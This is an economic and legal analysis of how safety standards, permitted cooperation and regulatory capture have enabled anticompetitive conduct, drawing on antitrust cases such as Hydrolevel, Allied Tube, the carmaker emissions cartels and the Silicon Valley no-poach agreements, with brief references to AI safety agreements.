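Regulated industries also produced or adopted important new technology. American airlines began flying jets in 1958 and replaced most of their propeller planes within about a decade. With fares fixed, an airline could win passengers by offering a faster flight, and rivals with older planes could not win them back by cutting fares. Fare competition would probably have favoured jets as well, since they were cheaper to run per seat on long routes. Regulation more clearly encouraged the use of costly planes like the DC-7.

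Bell Labs is stronger evidence that protected profits can support innovation. It invented cellular service and, in 1947, the transistor. Its parent company, AT&T, had a secure monopoly and could pay for research that might take decades to produce anything useful. Regulators let AT&T recover much of the cost through telephone charges. A firm in a competitive market would have found such research harder to justify, because rivals could have used many of the results without paying for the work.

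Inventing a product did not ensure that it reached customers quickly. Around the time of its breakup, AT&T predicted that there would be about a million cellular subscribers in 1999, but there were already 42 million in 1996. A company that underestimated demand by this much might not have rushed to offer cellular service even if the FCC had let it. This is a reason to want other firms in the market as well as a faster regulator.

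Supervision suppressed innovations most when they lowered prices or came from outsiders. Incumbents had more freedom to make improvements within their existing licences, and supervision encouraged such improvements where firms could win customers only through better service or where the regulator let them charge for research. For example, Southern could build the Big John car and run it at the old rates without the ICC's approval, but the ICC could stop Southern from passing the savings on to customers.

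## Safety as a reason, and a pretext, for restraints among competitors

Competitors have defended agreements among themselves as safety measures, much as AT&T defended its ban on outside telephone equipment. One antitrust expert polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a general exemption for AI safety agreements because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". In several of the best-documented cases, the danger was real, and the dispute was about whether it justified what the companies did.

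### How a standard can exclude a product

Private associations usually write safety standards through committees of volunteers. Many volunteers work for companies in the industry, because those companies employ most of the people who understand the product. A committee member may therefore have to judge a competitor's design.

The wording of a standard can also shut out competitors. A standard for the pipes that carry electrical wires could require a pipe to withstand a certain heat for an hour, or it could require the pipe to be steel. The second version keeps out every other material, however safe. The first can also keep out safe materials if the committee picks a test that steel passes easily but has little to do with real fires.

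Private standards are voluntary in principle, but buyers and governments can make them binding. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how this happened with the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopted the code into law with little or no change. Testing laboratories normally would not certify a product that failed to meet it, many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it, and many inspectors and contractors would not use products outside it. A manufacturer whose product the code excluded could still sell it legally in some places but would struggle to find buyers.

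### The boiler letter

The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a device that helps prevent boiler explosions by shutting off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a newer company whose device included a time delay.

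The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask the society whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped word the question so that the answer would be no. The society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer. He did not have to consult the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. A staff member signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

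The code required the device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. Hardin answered that if the device had a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. An appeals court later pointed out that a device placed high enough would stop the fuel in time despite the delay. Hardin had turned a requirement about when the fuel stopped into one about how the device was designed. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

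Hydrolevel complained in 1972. The society replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers stayed wary. In 1974, after a newspaper article about the case, the society investigated, but it did not discover James's part in the original letter and decided that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

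The other defendants settled, and the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its officials had done in its name, even if they had acted only to help their employers. The Court reasoned that allowing ignorance as a defence would encourage the society to supervise its committees as little as possible. Justice Powell objected that the society received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer now exposed it to crippling damages. The majority left room for honest committees, noting that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

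### The vote on plastic pipe

The steel companies in *Allied Tube* had a better safety argument. In 1980 Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. It claimed that plastic cost less to install than steel and was less likely to cause short circuits. But there was scientific reason to worry that plastic conduit might burn in high-rise fires and give off toxic fumes.

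The National Fire Protection Association published the electrical code. After one of its expert panels approved plastic conduit, the final decision went to a simple majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and others in the steel business recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and group leaders directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. Plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. Without the recruits, it would have won 390 to 164, assuming all 230 voted as instructed.

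The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. A jury later found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe, but that it had also subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before the tripling required by law.

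Allied relied on a rule from a 1961 case about railroads and truckers, under which competitors may jointly lobby the government for a law that hurts their rivals. Allied argued that trying to influence the code was a form of lobbying because so many governments adopted it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Allied could have presented evidence to the association or lobbied each state, but it had no immunity when it took part in the decision of a private body whose members had money at stake.

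The damages covered only the sales that Indian Head lost because of the code's direct influence on buyers. Indian Head sought nothing for sales lost because governments had enacted the code into law. Allied itself attributed most of the harm to those laws, so the compensation probably covered the smaller part.

The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The 1984 rule addressed the worry about high-rise fires while letting plastic compete in low buildings. That worry did not require the association to keep plastic out of low buildings in 1981.

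### The claim that competition itself is unsafe

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a broader safety argument. The society's code of ethics barred its 69,000 members from giving a client any price for comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do inferior work that would endanger the public.

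The Court declined to consider whether this was true. Under the rule of reason, it held, judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Anyone who thinks competition is bad for an industry has to persuade Congress to exempt it. Cars, drugs and many other products can cause serious harm if companies make them badly, so an exception for dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court also noted that the society's argument made sense only if the ban kept fees up. The society had once let its members bid on foreign projects where local practice required it, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that bidding is dangerous.

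The ruling still leaves room for genuine safety standards. A standard that sets the load a bridge must bear lets engineers compete on design and price. The Court noted that judges had upheld restraints on how companies market a product when the restraints protected the public without harming competition. The society could also ask permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A client acting alone may choose an engineer by reputation, as Congress had told federal agencies to do.

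Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rule. But he too thought this ban far too broad, because it applied even when a client had given every engineer complete information about the job.

### Agreements to hold back cleaner cars

Competitors can also agree to make their products no safer or cleaner than the law requires. Economists call clean air a public good because everyone breathes it whether or not they paid for it. A driver who pays extra for a cleaner engine gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so carmakers have little to gain from selling one. Cooperation looks like a natural solution, and in the 1960s the US government encouraged carmakers to develop antipollution devices together.

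In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had cooperated to impede pollution control. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the department accused them of delays since 1953, including holding back a device that controlled fumes leaking from the engine for a year. The companies had also agreed in 1955 to license their patents on such equipment to one another. Sharing patents can spread an invention faster, but it can also weaken the reason to invent, because a company gains no lead by developing a better device and need not fear that a rival will gain one.

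The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred them from exchanging confidential information about emission controls or conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. A regulator who asks several companies what is technically possible learns little if they have agreed on the answer. Because the case ended without findings of fact, it did not establish whether the allegations were true or how much any collusion delayed cleaner cars.

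In the European case, the companies admitted taking part. Many diesel cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more of it can remove more pollution, but the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. In June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on small tanks, typically 8 to 10 litres, that would last 10,000 kilometres. This meant a car could use at most about a litre per 1,000 kilometres.

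In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021), this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. Under the cartel, each company could be more confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

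BMW disputes that the talks affected its cars. Rebstock, in the BMW press release *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, says that the company fitted tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the talks were meant to help create a refilling network. Smaller tanks also had a public benefit, since a lighter car burns less fuel. The Commission did not have to measure any extra pollution, because it treated the agreement as by its nature capable of restricting competition. So the European case is good evidence that rivals will agree to limit a public good, but weaker evidence of how much they limited it.

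In a letter published as *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's competition department also listed joint work it did not object to.

| Joint work | Why the department accepted it |
| --- | --- |
| A standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, and cleaning was apparently no less effective |
| Minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could set stricter ones |
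| A shared software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set the dosing for its own cars |
| Planning a supply network | Companies shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form |

The department even accepted a common position on future emission laws, provided the companies did not use it to coordinate in the market. The American settlement had been stricter on this point.

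Antitrust enforcers can also discourage agreements that would make cars cleaner. In August 2019 the Justice Department opened a preliminary investigation of four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the federal government was proposing. *Preliminary Review of Allegations* (2024), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, examined claims that senior officials had opened the investigation under improper political influence.

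### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a safety rule even if it obeys the rule in full and pays the cost of complying. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs."

Suppose a rule makes every company in a market spend $20 million a year on testing. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million. If each kept 15 percent of its revenue as profit before the rule, the large company still makes almost $3 billion a year, but the small one goes from a $15 million profit to a $5 million loss. The large company gains overall if the rule gives it more than about $133 million a year in sales that smaller rivals would otherwise have made, which is less than 1 percent of its revenue.

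A rule that raises a rival's costs can be profitable even if the rival doesn't close. Suppose the three truckers act together and can carry a load for $40, while a newcomer could do it for $45. To keep the newcomer out, they charge just under $45, carry about 55 loads a week and clear $275. A new equipment rule then adds $5 to their cost per load and $25 to the newcomer's. They can now charge almost $70, and they clear about $750 a week on 30 loads. Driving out a rival by cutting prices would have meant losing money first, but the rule raises their profit immediately.

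The same arithmetic applies to a test that prevents deaths. A small company's boiler can explode as violently as a large company's, so exempting small companies could defeat the purpose of the test. Governments can sometimes keep the protection while excluding fewer competitors, for example by paying for the tests or by requiring less testing for less dangerous products. An incumbent that wants safety but opposes these changes probably also values the cost that testing imposes on its rivals.

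### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how a sincere group and a self-interested one can support the same rule without coordinating or even liking each other. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited when the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could quietly give them money.

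Sincere advocates of a safety rule, the Baptists, may be right even when bootleggers support it for profit. Plastic conduit might have been dangerous in tall buildings even though steel companies profited from saying so. Sincere support doesn't make a rule good, either. Critics accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of seeking to profit from it, but that accusation can't settle whether the regulation is needed.

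A company can have both motives, as the jury found Allied did. People who sell steel have more reason to study how plastic burns than to look for faults in steel, so they can come to sincerely believe a one-sided case. The effect on the company they exclude is the same whether or not they are sincere, so it is usually more useful to compare the rule with the danger than to examine motives. If a narrower rule would have given the same protection, as with plastic conduit in low buildings, safety doesn't explain the extra restriction.

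### Making standards harder to abuse

Most of this history comes from lawsuits, which gives a gloomy picture of standards. The boiler code required a device that prevents explosions, and nobody in *Hydrolevel* wanted to abolish it. Standards can also lower costs and let different companies' products work together, as the Antitrust and Associations Handbook's *Standards-Development Organizations* points out. In 1988 a federal appeals court, quoted in *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, said that a trade association is not by its nature a "walking conspiracy" and called standard-setting a legitimate and beneficial function of such associations.

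Most lower courts judge private standards by the rule of reason because of these benefits. But the Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube* that the benefits depend on expert judgment and on procedures that keep interested members from biasing the result. The usual safeguards are open membership, balanced voting and a right of appeal.

Open membership stops incumbents from keeping newcomers off a committee, but it also let the steel companies enrol 230 voters in a few months. Balanced voting is meant to prevent that, but whether it does depends on the rule. A rule that no single interest may cast more than a third of the votes would not have stopped the recruits, who made up only 29 percent of those voting. Requiring a two-thirds majority to overrule the expert panel would have saved the proposal.

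An appeal helps only if the people who hear it are independent and can look beyond literal compliance with the rules. Indian Head's appeal failed because the steel group had technically followed the rules, and Hydrolevel's complaint went back to a subcommittee that James now chaired. The society could have prevented much of the damage by making officials disclose their employers' interests and withdraw from decisions about competitors. Both companies eventually won antitrust suits, which they could not have done if the associations and their members had been immune.

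These procedures work less well when all the participants want the same thing. The German carmakers might well have chosen the same small tanks in a fair vote, because none of them stood to gain from larger ones. Balance in such a case requires members from outside the industry, such as public health officials or makers of pollution-control equipment, with enough votes and technical knowledge to affect the result.

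## How permitted cooperation spreads to prices, wages and hiring

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen could lawfully agree on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, but they also agreed to keep the tanks small. Economists have long suspected that firms allowed to cooperate on one thing will use the opportunity to collude on another. This is hard to test, because firms hide illegal agreements, and rivals may cooperate most in industries where they would have colluded anyway.

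### What a cartel needs

Members of a cartel have to agree on terms, notice when someone cheats, make cheating unprofitable and keep newcomers out. A simple model shows how the number of firms and the speed of detection matter.

Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product and together earn the monopoly profit π in each period, so that each gets π/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost π, until the others notice at the end of the period. They then compete the price down to cost forever, and nobody earns a rent again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar due next period. Staying in the cartel is worth (π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …), or (π/*n*)/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth π. Nobody gains by cheating if

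(π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

A period here is the time it takes to catch a firm that cheats. If firms can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, the condition therefore limits how long detection can take.

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.3 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 0.95 | 6.5 months |

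Real cartels are more fragile than the model implies, because it assumes that the firms have equal costs and enough capacity to each serve the whole market, that demand is steady and has no known end, that the other firms always catch a cheat, and that no newcomer or antitrust authority interferes. The condition also shows only that a cartel price would last once every firm expected it. The firms still have to agree on a price, which is much easier if they can talk.

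Lawful cooperation can help firms run a cartel. A meeting about research gives executives a chance to talk about prices. Sharing each firm's sales data helps members catch cheating sooner. A joint patent pool or technical standard can keep out newcomers, as the electrical code kept out plastic conduit.

A joint project can also give firms a way to punish price cutters. Suppose the three truckers share a depot that saves each of them $100 a week, and they agree to expel anyone who cuts prices. The discount factor they need to sustain the agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.60, because a cheat now loses the depot as well as its share of the $900. Firms that sell in several markets can also retaliate against a cheat in all of them. *Multi-market contact and competition* (Chicu and Ziebarth, 2013) found that cement prices during the Depression rose by about 4.3 percent with each standard deviation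 of extra contact between firms across markets.

### Research joint ventures

The best statistical evidence on whether cooperation spreads comes from research joint ventures, in which firms share research results. Since 1984, American firms have been able to get milder antitrust treatment by registering such ventures with the government, and economists use the register to study them.

In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2010), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts examined 785 ventures registered from 1985 to 1999 and matched their members to financial data on publicly traded companies. They reasoned that a venture that only lowers costs should help its members sell more and gain market share. Members that collude raise prices or cut output, and so lose share to rivals outside the venture.

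On average, joining a venture had no clear effect on a firm's market share. But firms that joined only ventures without direct competitors gained about 3.4 percentage points over three years. Among firms that met competitors in their ventures, the quarter with the largest networks of competitors lost 2.8 points, the middle half lost 0.9, and the quarter with the smallest networks showed no significant change. Duso and colleagues, who treated a loss of market share as a sign of collusion, estimated that membership began to reduce a firm's share once its ventures connected it to about 18 percent of its competitors. Of the 678 firms that ever met a competitor in a venture, 198 passed that threshold.

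Larger networks of firms that did not compete gained market share, which counts against the explanation that large partnerships lose share simply because they are hard to manage. Companies already losing market share to newcomers may also have been more likely to form partnerships. The study controls for each firm's earlier market share and uses its past patents to predict whether it would join a partnership, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The authors had no price data, so they could only infer collusion.

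*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) takes a different approach, using a 1993 change in the Justice Department's leniency policy. From then on, the first firm to report a cartel automatically escaped prosecution if no investigation had begun, and its employees were protected too. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The change made collusion riskier, because any partner might report it, but didn't make joint research less useful. If firms joined ventures only for the research, they should have kept joining at the same rate.

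Firms were less likely to join ventures under the new policy. Among ventures registered from 1986 to 2001, the probability of joining fell by an average of 41 percent for makers of computers and semiconductors, 34 percent for telecommunications firms and 33 percent for oil refiners. In an earlier version of the paper, Sovinsky and Helland (2019) estimated an average drop of 30 percent. The probabilities were small to begin with. A long-distance telephone company, for instance, had a 5.8 percent chance of joining a given venture in a given year, and the new policy lowered it by about 1.4 percentage points.

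The policy applied to every firm at once, so Sovinsky had no unaffected group for comparison, and anything else that discouraged ventures after 1993 could look like an effect of leniency. Congress also extended the milder antitrust treatment to joint production that year, which favored ventures. A better test is whether the drop was larger for ventures whose members controlled more of their market, since those would be the most useful for collusion. The drop was generally larger for such ventures in the computer industry but, if anything, smaller among long-distance telephone companies. The results for oil are the least reliable because the data omit the big state-owned producers.

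Both studies infer collusion from indirect signs and use the same register, but if both results are wrong, they are wrong for different reasons. In one proven case, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron also took part but avoided prosecution by applying for leniency. Companies in the cartel had worked together in research ventures, including the semiconductor consortium SEMATECH.

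The same research gives reasons not to treat every venture as a cartel. Duso and colleagues found that firms spent more on research after joining ventures without competitors. Gugler and Siebert (2004) studied semiconductor makers and concluded that research ventures could be a workable alternative to mergers, possibly with similar efficiency gains and without the added market power. Neither study directly shows that prices stayed down, but both are consistent with the view that the main danger comes from large networks of direct competitors.

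### What industries did after their codes fell

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let firms restrict competition openly, so it is better evidence on whether collusion outlasts permission than on whether it spreads to new subjects. President Roosevelt believed that excessive competition had deepened the Depression. The Act exempted an industry from antitrust law if it wrote a "code of fair competition", raised wages and bargained with unions. *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004) reports that by 1934 codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80 percent of private employment outside farming.

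Most codes restricted competition, often with minimum prices. Some contained an open-price system, which gave rivals advance notice of a price cut, as the truck bureaus later did. Rivals then had time to talk the firm out of the cut.

The Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935. Over the next year, the secretary of the interior received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions. The companies used basing-point pricing, in which every mill quotes the price at an agreed city plus freight from there, so a buyer gets the same quote from all of them. The attorney general announced he would not prosecute.

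The steelmakers may have continued because they had learned to cooperate under the code, but they had used similar pricing formulas long before 1933. They also had little reason to fear prosecution, since the Justice Department brought an average of 6.5 antitrust cases a year from 1935 to 1938, down from 12.5 in the 1920s. Cole and Ohanian argue that the government deliberately tolerated collusion in industries that paid high wages.

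Studies of many industries disagree about whether the codes made collusion easier. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, estimated how concentrated an industry had to be for collusion to be worthwhile. The threshold was 60 percent in 1933, disappeared in 1935 and returned at 38 percent in 1937, which suggests that the codes made collusion easier even after they ended. Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, compared the same industries in each year and found no such shift. He also found that the codes had no effect on profit margins while they were in force, probably because firms could not enforce many of the provisions.

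Permission to cooperate was evidently not enough to sustain cooperation, since many firms were violating their codes by 1934. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* attributes this largely to a change in expectations. Firms at first overestimated the risk of punishment, which included losing the government's Blue Eagle emblem and facing a consumer boycott. They cheated more once they saw that the government was unlikely to act.

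However, Schuldt and Taylor (2018) found in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* that industries that already had trade associations colluded more successfully under the Recovery Act. This is the evidence from the Act most relevant to the spread of cooperation, because firms had usually formed those associations for other purposes.

### Surcharges on air freight and agreements on shipping cars

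Airlines had set cargo rates together at IATA conferences for decades before some of them formed a secret cartel. In 1997 IATA's members adopted a plan for a common fuel surcharge tied to an index of fuel prices. The Department of Transportation refused to approve the plan in March 2000. According to the European Commission, several airlines had by then begun to coordinate fuel surcharges privately, and they continued until 2006.

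A surcharge suited a cartel because the airlines could agree on one figure instead of thousands of separate rates, and could easily see whether a competitor was charging it. The airlines later added a security surcharge, and agreed not to pay freight forwarders a commission on either surcharge. The European Commission fined 11 airlines about €799 million in 2010. A court annulled that decision on procedural grounds, and the Commission imposed new fines of about €776 million in 2017. In the United States, more than 20 airlines paid criminal fines totalling over $1.8 billion. Lufthansa had reported the cartel and escaped fines in both the EU and the United States.

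Lines that carry new cars across the ocean formed a similar cartel from 2006 to 2012. They were used to renting space on one another's ships, which was lawful, and conferences in their industry had fixed rates for more than a century. Under what they called the rule of respect, each line left the others' established customers alone by quoting a high price or not bidding. The Commission fined four groups €395 million in 2018. A fifth, the Japanese line MOL, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

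American antitrust immunity did not cover the car carriers' secret agreement, because they had not filed it with the Federal Maritime Commission, and several lines pleaded guilty to crimes. But in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Shipping Act barred their customers from suing for damages under federal antitrust law, even though the agreement was unfiled. The ruling meant that a law written to permit supervised cooperation also shielded carriers that avoided supervision from one of the main penalties for collusion.

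These histories do not prove that permitted cooperation caused the secret cartels. Air freight and car shipping each have a limited number of large carriers selling similar services, which makes collusion easier even without permission to cooperate. Makers of vitamins and of lysine, an additive for animal feed, formed large international cartels in the 1990s, although their industries had no tradition of antitrust immunity. The cases show, however, that firms with a lawful way to cooperate may still prefer an unlawful one, especially after a regulator has turned them down.

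### Agreements not to recruit

In the mid-2000s, several Silicon Valley companies agreed not to cold-call one another's employees, meaning that recruiters would not approach people who had not applied for a job. Apple made such agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google made them with Intel and Intuit, though the Intuit agreement restricted only Google. Pixar and Lucasfilm made the same promise and also agreed that each would tell the other when it offered a job to one of the other's employees, and would not improve the offer if the employee's current company tried to match it.

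Cold calls affect the pay of people who never change jobs. An engineer who hears that another company would pay 20 percent more can ask for a raise and tell colleagues about the call. Without such calls, an employer can more easily pay less than its competitors would.

The companies had many lawful connections. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board from 2006 to 2009, and Intel's chief executive sat on Google's. Violations were easy to notice because an employee who received a call might mention it at work. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Schmidt, and Google fired the recruiter. Jobs also proposed an agreement to Palm, another phone maker, whose chief executive replied that it was probably illegal. Jobs responded by pointing to Apple's patents.

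The Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010 over agreements not to recruit each other's staff, and settled with them the same day. It sued Lucasfilm that December. The department accepted that companies working on a joint project might need a limited agreement of this kind, but these agreements covered all employees, whatever their job and whether or not they worked on a joint project. The settlements barred such agreements for five years and included no fine or admission of wrongdoing.

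Employees then sued for lost pay on behalf of about 64,000 technical staff. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, and eventually paid $415 million. The settlements totaled $435 million, or about $6,800 per person before lawyers' fees, while the employees' expert had estimated total losses at about $3 billion. The economist Matthew Gibson later estimated that the agreements had lowered salaries at the companies by about 5 percent.

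Apple and Google became fierce competitors in phones while refraining from recruiting each other's engineers. Anyone looking only at the price or quality of phones would have missed this collusion. Companies can collude over hiring even when they have little reason to collude over customers. Intel and Google, for example, sold very different products but wanted many of the same people.

### Limits on what rivals exchange

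American courts have long allowed competitors to share some kinds of information but not others. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange in which hardwood producers sent one another detailed reports on individual sales while their association urged them to limit production. Four years later it allowed flooring makers to share average costs and past prices, because the reports did not identify the parties to a sale and the association published its statistics. In 1969 it ruled against cardboard box makers that told one another, on request, the latest prices they had charged particular customers.

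A Danish experiment suggests that publishing individual firms' prices can weaken competition even when the government means to help buyers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that better-informed buyers would bargain harder. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. As in ocean shipping, discounts had kept the market competitive only while they stayed secret.

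In the 1990s the American antitrust agencies told hospitals and doctors how to share price and wage data without provoking a lawsuit. A third party had to collect the data, and it had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of it, so that nobody could work out what any one provider charged. An industry with only four firms could never meet that standard. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can draw useful conclusions even from old, combined data.

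The no-poaching settlements instead limited the scope of agreements. They allowed a written promise not to recruit when a genuine joint project required one, but the promise had to name the project, cover only the staff likely to work on it, and state when the promise would end.

Rules like these apply to one exchange or agreement at a time, so they can miss a network of them. In 1999 the oil company Chevron met at most five of its 31 competitors (16 percent) in any single research venture, which is below the 18 percent at which Duso and colleagues began to see signs of collusion. Across all its ventures, however, it met nine, or 29 percent.

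## Whether safety regulators are captured less than price regulators

The Civil Aeronautics Board and the ICC controlled prices and entry, the two things a cartel most needs to control. A safety agency decides how companies must test an aircraft or ventilate a cotton mill but doesn't set their profits, so an industry should have less to gain from capturing it. Companies still try to influence safety agencies, sometimes to burden rivals or to get weaker rules.

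### Who pays and who benefits

In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation into four kinds by whether a few people or many bear its costs and whether a few or many receive its benefits.

| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few people pay | Interest-group politics: railroads and barge lines fight over a grain rate | Entrepreneurial politics: carmakers have to fit safety equipment |
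| Many people pay | Client politics: a board keeps new airlines out | Majoritarian politics: Congress outlaws cartels |

Price-and-entry regulation is usually what Wilson called client politics. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) give the example of American peanut quotas and price supports, which in the mid-1980s cost each consumer $1.23 a year and brought each peanut farmer $11,100. Most safety regulation is what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A few companies pay for it and many people become slightly safer, so by Olson's logic the companies should usually be able to block it. Wilson argued that a politician, campaigner or journalist can overcome this by rousing the public, often after a disaster. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, for instance, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe.

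Disasters also affect how officials behave. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect hearings and headlines, while one who delays a good drug seldom hears from the patients it would have helped. *Drug Kingpin*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology that is critical of the FDA, describes this imbalance. The imbalance makes an agency cautious, which costs the industry money. Such an agency isn't captured, though it may still serve patients badly.

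Wilson's table explains how a safety rule begins better than it explains what happens later. Public attention gives some protection against capture, but it comes and goes, while the companies deal with the agency every day, as in Bernstein's life cycle. Moss and Carpenter summarize a study of American mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that enforcement depended on the agency's political leadership and on public attention to mining accidents, in addition to the industry's influence.

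### Keeping rivals out and weakening the rules

Moss and Carpenter distinguish capture that builds entry barriers from "corrosive capture," in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or repealed. They think corrosive capture is probably more common today, because many industry-specific regulators no longer exist and health, safety and environmental rules have multiplied. Some companies still want stricter rules. According to Lancieri and colleagues, for example, Hewlett-Packard has pushed for tighter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

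The two kinds of capture do different harm. Suppose each load on the trucking route does $30 of damage to people living along the road, and better brakes would prevent it but add $10 to the cost of a load. With a brake rule and competition, truckers charge $50 a load and carry 50 loads a week, and customers gain $1,250 a week. Under corrosive capture, the agency lets truckers go without the better brakes. The price falls to $40 and customers gain $1,800 a week, but people along the road lose the same amount, so the traffic has no net benefit to society.

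Now suppose the agency enforces the rule but approves only a brake that the three incumbents control. Nobody gets hurt, but the price rises to $75. Customers gain only about $310, and the truckers collect $625. On these numbers, corrosive capture costs society four times as much as exclusion. If each load did $15 of damage, the two would cost society about the same.

Customers have a reason to complain about the $75 price but not about missing brakes that save them $10 a load, so corrosive capture can put the industry and its customers on the same side.

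The remedies differ too. Repealing a rule that keeps out newcomers would let them back in, but repeal would give an industry that seeks weaker regulation what it wanted. Moss and Carpenter therefore suggest replacing an agency that such an industry has weakened, as France did with its drug regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

### Cotton mills, smelters and factory inspections

Rose used share prices to measure what truckers lost from deregulation, and the same method can test whether a rule helps the companies that must obey it. If their shares rise on news of the rule, investors may expect it to hurt competitors more. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* cites a study by Robin Prager that linked the creation of the ICC to a rise in the value of railroads.

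Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, reported gains of this kind from two health and environmental measures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, tightened the limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. Maloney and McCormick found unusual gains in the monthly returns of 14 textile companies over a year. The second measure was a 1973 court decision requiring states to stop air in clean regions from getting much worse. It made new smelters harder to build, and shares in companies that already owned copper, lead and zinc smelters rose.

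The cotton result has not held up well. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, repeated the test with more of the events that led to the rule. No single event moved textile shares significantly. Together, the events either hurt the industry or made no difference, and the best estimate was that cotton companies lost about 23 percent of their value. Larger companies did no better than smaller ones. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, note that the 1986 study used daily returns. That makes it the more convincing of the two, because many things besides a dust rule can move textile shares over a year.

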